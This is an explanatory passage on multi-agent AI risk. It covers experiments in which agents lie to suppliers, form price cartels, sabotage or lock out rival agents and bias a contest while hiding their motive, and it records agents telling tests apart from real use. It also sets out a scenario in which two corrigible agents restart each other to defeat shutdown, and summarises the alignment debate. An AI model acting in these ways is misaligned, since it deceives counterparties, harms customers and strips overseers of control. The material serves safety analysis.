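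The loss can't come from giving up cartels, because an agent in the solo test has no competitors to collude with. The two kinds of training Anthropic removed could have had different effects. An agent trained to get good terms from dishonest suppliers may learn that lying helps, but one trained only to recognise lies has no such reason to become dishonest. By removing both, Anthropic made Opus 4.8 more honest but easier to exploit, much like the agents with guilt in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

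Anthropic has since separately tested agents' ability to recognise lies. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice contradictions, although nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Because the agents had no opportunity to lie, the test measured resistance to deception without rewarding deception. It did not show whether training on such a test would leave an agent's honesty intact.

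### Choosing agents by profit

An operator that compared the two Claude models only by final balance would have chosen Opus 4.7 at either setting. The balance includes what an agent gained by lying but not what its suppliers and customers lost. A developer that removes training of this kind may lose business to one that keeps it, even though removing it mostly benefits people who never chose the model. Owners had a similar problem with difference rewards, because each did better by leaving its own agent selfish.

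Misconduct and profit do not always go together, however. GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524 in the solo test and quoted real prices to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in these tests, had the highest average of any model as of September, at $15,515.

An operator still couldn't rely on profit to identify the honest agent. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, did lie to suppliers and averaged $14,428. Andon Labs puts the fees for a year-long run at $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra averaged $14,705 and Sol $14,324, a difference smaller than the margin of error on Astra's average. An operator that kept whichever agent did better in a trial could easily choose the dishonest one by chance.

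Operators might choose differently if they had to bear the costs their agents imposed on others. If an operator had to pay the refunds its agent wrongly refused, plus a penalty, the $108 a game that Opus 5 apparently saved would become a loss, provided somebody detected enough of the refusals. False quotes are harder to deal with, because a supplier usually can't see what its competitors charged.

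### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Arena agents know from the start that they have competitors, but in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents discovered this only as they worked. Three copies of the same model each had to translate a shared Python program into a different language. Each copy worked on its own virtual computer and could make changes on a fourth, where the program ran. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes with each model.

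Agents based on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although at first each agent was only following its instructions. They made this assumption true when they began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', for example by cutting off another agent's access or disguising their own actions.

The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Only one language could win, but a conflict that never ended could leave the program unusable for everyone. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

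- Force: one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue the conflict.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

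The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counted some episodes as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. More capable agents can also take forceful action sooner. Anthropic therefore treats the ability to carry out a task and the willingness to deal fairly with others as separate qualities. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider that the other agents might have their own goals.

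When agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, they often apologised in messages or files, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest, which the best-performing programming language would win. Like a contract, such a contest commits agents that would otherwise keep fighting to accept the result. But the agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that reason. The other agents lost and gave up their tasks.

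A truce of this kind is not obviously good for the users, since two of the three instructions went unfulfilled and no human had agreed to the contest. An agent that keeps fighting for its user damages the shared program, but it may give away something its user wanted if it bargains freely. Asking a human avoids both problems, but requires someone who is available to answer and has authority over all three tasks.

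Agents can also have trouble sharing code even when their goals agree. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 proposed changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. Anthropic describes poor coordination in this project but no sabotage, which suggests the incompatible instructions caused the sabotage in the other experiment.

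### Congestion from identical choices

Agents can block one another without hostility. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A simple model shows why agents might do this even if each of them understands the problem. Suppose n agents compete for S places, and each agent's share of the places equals its share of the requests. If a request costs c, measured as a fraction of what a place is worth, an agent that sends x_i requests earns

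S · x_i/(x_1 + … + x_n) − c·x_i

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, every agent sends

x = S·(n − 1)/(n²·c)

Each agent gets S/n places, the same number it would get if every agent sent far fewer requests. Together the agents spend S·(n − 1)/n on requests, so ten agents waste 90% of what the places are worth. Halving the cost of a request doubles the number sent. With 117 places, ten agents would send 2.4 million requests if each request cost about 1/23,000 of the value of a place. Sending a request takes a program very little effort, so numbers like these are plausible.

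The extra requests are an externality, since each one lowers every other agent's chance of getting a place. An engineer who tested one agent alone would see frequent requests and quick service. The obvious remedies are to raise c with a small fee or to allow each agent only one open request at a time.

Congestion is worse when the agents are similar. Suppose 30 copies of a model must each choose one of 30 time slots, and each slot can serve one agent. If the same reasoning leads them all to the first slot, only one is served. If each picks a slot at random, about 19 are served on average. If they can agree on who takes which slot, all 30 are served. Without communicating, copies with the same information can spread out only by choosing at random, which a model that favours one answer does badly.

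Anthropic saw this tendency in several settings. In an early version of the fantasy game project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents could build anything impressive and could talk to each other, but more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

Similarity can help when agents benefit from making the same choice, but that choice may be a bad one. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. A shared forum could help agents divide up slots or agree on limits, though Anthropic expects that whether this works will depend on the agents' instructions and motivation. Agents in real use will have different histories and often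 different models, so they should behave less uniformly than these copies did.

### Simulated misconduct and real systems

Many of the agents in these business tests knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 justified one cartel on the grounds that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were simulated too. Such agents might behave better towards real people. But awareness of a test can also improve behaviour, as when Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it thought collusion was probably against the rules. The tests could therefore make agents look better or worse than they would be with real people, and more realistic tests may not easily fix this. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by Anthropic, Opus 4.8 distinguished real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy.

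Far less evidence comes from deployment. The company behind Vending-Bench also operates real vending machines, and it drew on that experience when it added hostile suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to the simulation. This is evidence that these difficulties are realistic, but not that the cartels are, because cartels need competing agents. Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real use inspired the experiment with incompatible instructions, but it gives no figures for how often such conflicts occur.

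In July 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved during an evaluation, and their misconduct reached real computer systems outside it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that conduct spread from agent to agent and that some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Models of agents that each pursue their own reward do not predict this.

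## Whether aligning each agent separately is enough, 2018 to 2026

Most research on AI safety aims to align an agent with its user, which means getting it to do what the user wants, or at least to try. Most owners would consider some of the misconduct in the business simulations a failure of alignment, but not all of it. An owner who cares only about profit, for example, may be happy with a price cartel. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble among agents would remain if every agent served its user faithfully.

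### Two faithful agents

Suppose the items in the item game belong to two users, who each send an agent to trade. V1 and V2 now measure what the users get, and each agent wants exactly what its user wants. Defecting is still dominant, so both agents keep their items and each user gets 1 instead of 2. Making the agents more loyal would not help, because they are already perfectly loyal. Hammond and colleagues claim more generally that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. They cite Dafoe and colleagues, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and David Manheim in support.

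The example assumes that the users care little about each other. If user 1 values user 2's payoff at w times their own, a faithful agent 1 pursues V1 + w·V2. The slope of this objective in p1 is −1 + 2w, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds 1/2. The agents in the example defect because they faithfully serve selfish users. A developer could build agents that give more weight to strangers' payoffs than their users do, but a customer might then prefer a competitor's agent.

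Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that several powerful AI systems could fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results, even if developers had aligned each one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the article, illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. The example also gives some support to the view that aligning each agent separately is enough, since the two governments did reach a bargain.

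### Which failures alignment leaves in place

In 2018 Manheim described five ways in which agents can go wrong because of other agents:

- Accidental steering: several agents change a shared system in ways that at least one of them did not expect, as the two booksellers on Amazon did.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible.
- Adversarial misalignment: one agent exploits its knowledge of what another is trying to achieve.
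- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent feeds another false or selected evidence.
- Goal co-option: one agent takes control of a system that another runs on or depends on.

In the last three, the victim may be perfectly aligned. Its user loses because somebody else's agent has found a weakness.

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. The last column of the table addresses whether aligning each agent separately is enough in each of their three classes.

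| Failure | Agents' goals | Example | Effect of aligning each agent with its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Thirty copies of a model choose the same time slot | Little, because they already want the same result |
| Conflict | Different | Two agents keep their items | None, if the users are selfish |
| Collusion | Different, in a setting where they should compete | Sellers keep prices high | Possibly harmful, because the owners profit |

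Collusion is the hardest problem to solve by aligning agents with their users. A seller's agent that became more faithful to a greedy owner would collude more effectively, and the buyers who would pay higher prices are not its users.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may have private information or be unable to make credible promises. Feedback loops between them may run out of control, and competition may select for bad behaviour. Small changes in the connections between agents can alter a whole network, and connected agents can attack one another in new ways. A group may also acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. Some of these conditions apply to safety methods too, because many proposals for safer AI use one model to check another, and the two might collude.

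### Critch's case for studying groups

In 2020 Critch and Krueger classified AI safety problems by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that carry it out. Most work on alignment deals with one person and one system. They argued that the world was heading towards many of each, and that computer scientists should pay more attention to that case.

Critch also argued that companies will pay for research on aligning one system with one user, because they want products that do what customers ask. But when many systems together cause harm, he argued, preventing it is often nobody's job. He compared this to a patient receiving a huge medical bill because a form was missing. The patient, the doctor's office and others could each have caught the mistake, so none of them is clearly responsible. Krueger, his co-author, disagreed on one point, doubting that commercial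 incentives would solve even the one-user problem well enough or soon enough.

In a discussion of *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) said that giving everyone a faithful agent does not automatically make society safer, because it amounts to "turning up the volume" on what each person already wants. He said an agent also has to fit into society, meaning that other people can see what it does and tell that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he said, they will fight over it. He assigned the largest share of his probability of human extinction to causes other than systems misaligned with their users or creators.

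He developed this in a 2021 essay about "robust agent-agnostic processes". Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes a definition of these as processes in a group that don't depend much on which agent carries out which part. His examples include wars and economies. In one of his stories, companies hand their management to AI systems, and each board at first meets regularly to check that its system is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act with fewer of them. This is a social dilemma, because each board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings but can't risk being the only slow company. The companies end up trading mainly with each other and using up resources that people need to survive.

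### Christiano's and Shah's replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered that the AI managers in this story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they could be doing much better for their boards and know it. An aligned manager that foresaw the disaster would tell its board and look for a way out with the other companies. Christiano regards a system that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, as a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

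Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a manager can be highly aligned and still fall short in ways that add up. He points out that 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). That would be the chance of a million safe decisions in a row if each were safe with probability 0.9999 and failures were independent. Real failures tend to cluster, and people can repair most of them, so we can conclude only that "almost aligned" may not be good enough when nobody is checking.

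Christiano also doubted that competition would drive out human values quickly, because protecting them costs so little. Suppose one group saves 95% of its income while the average is 99%. By his estimate, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share is multiplied by

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) = 0.69

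so the loss is closer to a third, which helps his argument. But the result depends heavily on the cost. A group that saved only 25% would keep about a thousandth of its original share. Critch's concern is with an earlier period, in which companies that ignore human values gain small advantages that attract no attention from regulators but accumulate.

In his comments on Critch's 2020 essay, Christiano described two things that could happen after alignment succeeds. Firms and governments could use the same techniques to align AI with an organisation instead of a person. AI systems that represent individuals could also take part in markets and democracies, as people do now. He accepted that many serious problems would remain and that an aligned system is not automatically a good negotiator. He called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, though he did not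 expect that work to look much like computer science.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, took a position between the two. In 2020 he estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if people concerned about the long-term future did no extra work on it. He was inclined to give a similar probability to the risks from interactions among many systems. Critch thought these risks were far more likely to cause extinction, but Shah disagreed because governments already try to prevent such harms. He also thought an hour of technical work would achieve more on alignment, which is a better-defined problem, but was unsure which field to recommend. In 2021 he wrote that stories like Critch's require failures of both alignment and coordination, and become implausible if people fix either.

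Shah's observation weakens both of the stronger positions, at least for these stories, but it does not apply to every case in this subject. The item game with two faithful agents requires only a failure of coordination, as does a cartel.

### What faithful agents need in order to bargain

Christiano's side expects capable agents to find the bargains their users would want. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned agents to design more cooperative ones. She also argued that uncooperative agents have a reason to make themselves cooperative even if they see only a small chance that others will do the same.

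How small the chance can be depends on how long the agents expect to deal with each other. In the repeated item game, suppose the other agent follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. An agent that adopts grim trigger loses 1 in the first round if its partner defects, but gains 1 a round over mutual defection if its partner also cooperates. Compared with always defecting, adopting grim trigger pays when

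q > (1 − δ)/δ

where δ is again the chance of another round. If δ is 0.99, a chance of just over 1% is enough, so Kosoy's argument works well. If δ is 0.8, the agent needs a chance above 25%, and if δ is below 1/2 no chance is high enough. The argument therefore has least force where one move can settle the matter, as a successful cyber-attack might.

An enforceable agreement can replace a long relationship, but someone has to enforce it, as the experimenters did in CoopEval. Defenders of the alignment-first view expect governments to do this in the most dangerous cases. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. On this view, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and aligned advisers would warn their leaders in time. That is plausible for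 a visible threat of extinction, but much less so for a price cartel in vending machines or for assistants that book every table in town, which governments may not notice.

Critics of the view replied that leaders might hand military decisions to systems that are good at most things but bad at bargaining. Each system could commit to a threat in good faith, and a war could start too fast for anyone to intervene. Christiano's side found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that could not forecast such a war, and argued that an aligned adviser should at least tell them how likely it is.

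Even agents that bargain in good faith can fail to reach a deal if they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose two agents can share a gain of 10 if they agree on a split. Agent 1 insists on an equal split and demands 5. Agent 2 thinks the shares should reflect what each side spent and demands 6. Both rules are reasonable, and each agent refuses offers it considers unfair so that others won't exploit its user. But the demands add up to 11, so the agents don't agree and both users get nothing.

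Different beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose that standing firm earns 3 if the other agent gives way and −10 if it doesn't, while giving way always earns 1. If each agent thinks the other will give way with probability 0.9, each expects standing firm to earn 0.9·3 − 0.1·10 = 1.7, so both stand firm and get −10. More intelligence helps only if it leads the agents to revise these beliefs before they act, and information about another agent's private intentions is hard to get.

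A shared goal does not remove every difficulty either, because the agents need a common scale for their users' interests. Let the agents in the item game agree to maximise the sum of their scores, but suppose that agent 1 scores everything on a scale three times as large as agent 2's. The sum is

3·V1 + V2 = 4 − p1 + 5·p2

which is highest when agent 2 hands over its item and agent 1 keeps its own. The users get 3 and 0, a total of 3 instead of 4. Each agent ranks the outcomes exactly as its user does, and the two cooperate fully, yet the result is worse than a simple exchange. This happens whenever one scale is more than twice the other.

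Developers could settle such matters before they release their agents, for example by agreeing on a rule for fair division. Torges argues that developers are better placed to do this than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the AI systems. But developers compete with each other and don't know in advance which bargains their agents will face. Users must also want the bargain, and a user who expects to win a conflict, or who gains from a cartel, may tell a faithful agent to refuse the agreement that would be best for everyone.

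### Safe agents in an unsafe group

A group can also behave worse than its members when all of them work for the same client. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single models with teams of aligned models on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams' solutions served the business goal better but were more misaligned. Better bargaining between users would not solve this, because the members of a team did not have separate users. But a developer who controls the whole team can test and train it as a single system, which is impossible when the agents belong to rival companies.

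Agents that are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, including an order to shut down. Suppose two agents keep a website running. Each stops at once when an operator tells it to, and each must start a replacement if the other disappears. If the operator stops the first agent, the second starts a new copy of it. If the operator then stops the second, the new copy replaces it. Both agents have obeyed every order, but the operator can't shut down the pair without stopping both before either can start a replacement.

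The example depends on each agent treating an order as applying only to itself. A better rule would forbid an agent from replacing another agent that a person has deliberately stopped. To follow that rule, an agent has to know why the other one stopped, and no test of a single agent on its own would show whether it knows.

Groups of corrigible agents can also go uncorrected when there is no technical obstacle to correcting them. Even if every AI manager in Critch's story would slow down as soon as its board asked, no board would ask if slowing down alone meant losing business to the other companies. A general slowdown would then not happen, although all the boards would prefer one. Christiano could fairly answer that this is a problem among the boards, of a kind that existed before AI. But it still limits the value of corrigibility, which protects people only if someone has a reason to correct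 the agents.

One agent's willingness to accept correction can also depend on its opponent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models an agent that defends against an adversary, is unsure which of two games they are playing, and can ask a human what to do. In general, the agent is more likely to ask when it is more uncertain, but it never has a reason to ask if the human is sure to choose the action with the lowest payoff. Whether it asks also depends on the adversary's strategy, so a developer who has measured an agent's deference against one opponent can't assume that it will be the same against another.

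### Institutions for agents that can be copied

Both sides of the dispute want better institutions, meaning public rules and someone to apply them, but they disagree about how much of the work is new. Christiano thinks reasonably aligned AI systems will face much the same coordination problems as people do, so improving existing institutions is usually worth more than research on groups of learning agents. Critch thinks the problem is different in kind for AI systems and expects technical inventions to help, in the way that programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) can carry out an agreement automatically.

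Daniel Filan, commenting on Critch's 2020 essay, objected to its favourable tone towards demands for regulation, because established companies often gain influence over their regulator, which then treats them leniently and new competitors strictly. Critch replied that early rules such as the European Union's data protection law are valuable mainly because they establish that the public has a say in what companies' systems may do. Filan's objection is especially relevant to pricing agents, since adding another seller lowered prices more than any other remedy in Garra's experiments, and a regulator influenced by established companies would keep new sellers out.

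Institutions designed for people may also need changes to work for software. Hammond and colleagues stress that AI systems are easy to duplicate, whereas a person who cheats can't come back with a new identity. Suppose agents in the item game cooperate with newcomers and refuse to deal with known cheats, but a cheat can return under a new name for a fee F. The cheat then earns 3 − F in every round by cheating new partners, compared with 2 for an honest agent. Reputation deters cheating only if F is more than 1, the gain from cheating once. An institution could charge such a fee, or tie each agent to an owner who is liable for what it does. Without either, agents could protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with newcomers, but honest newcomers would then lose out too.
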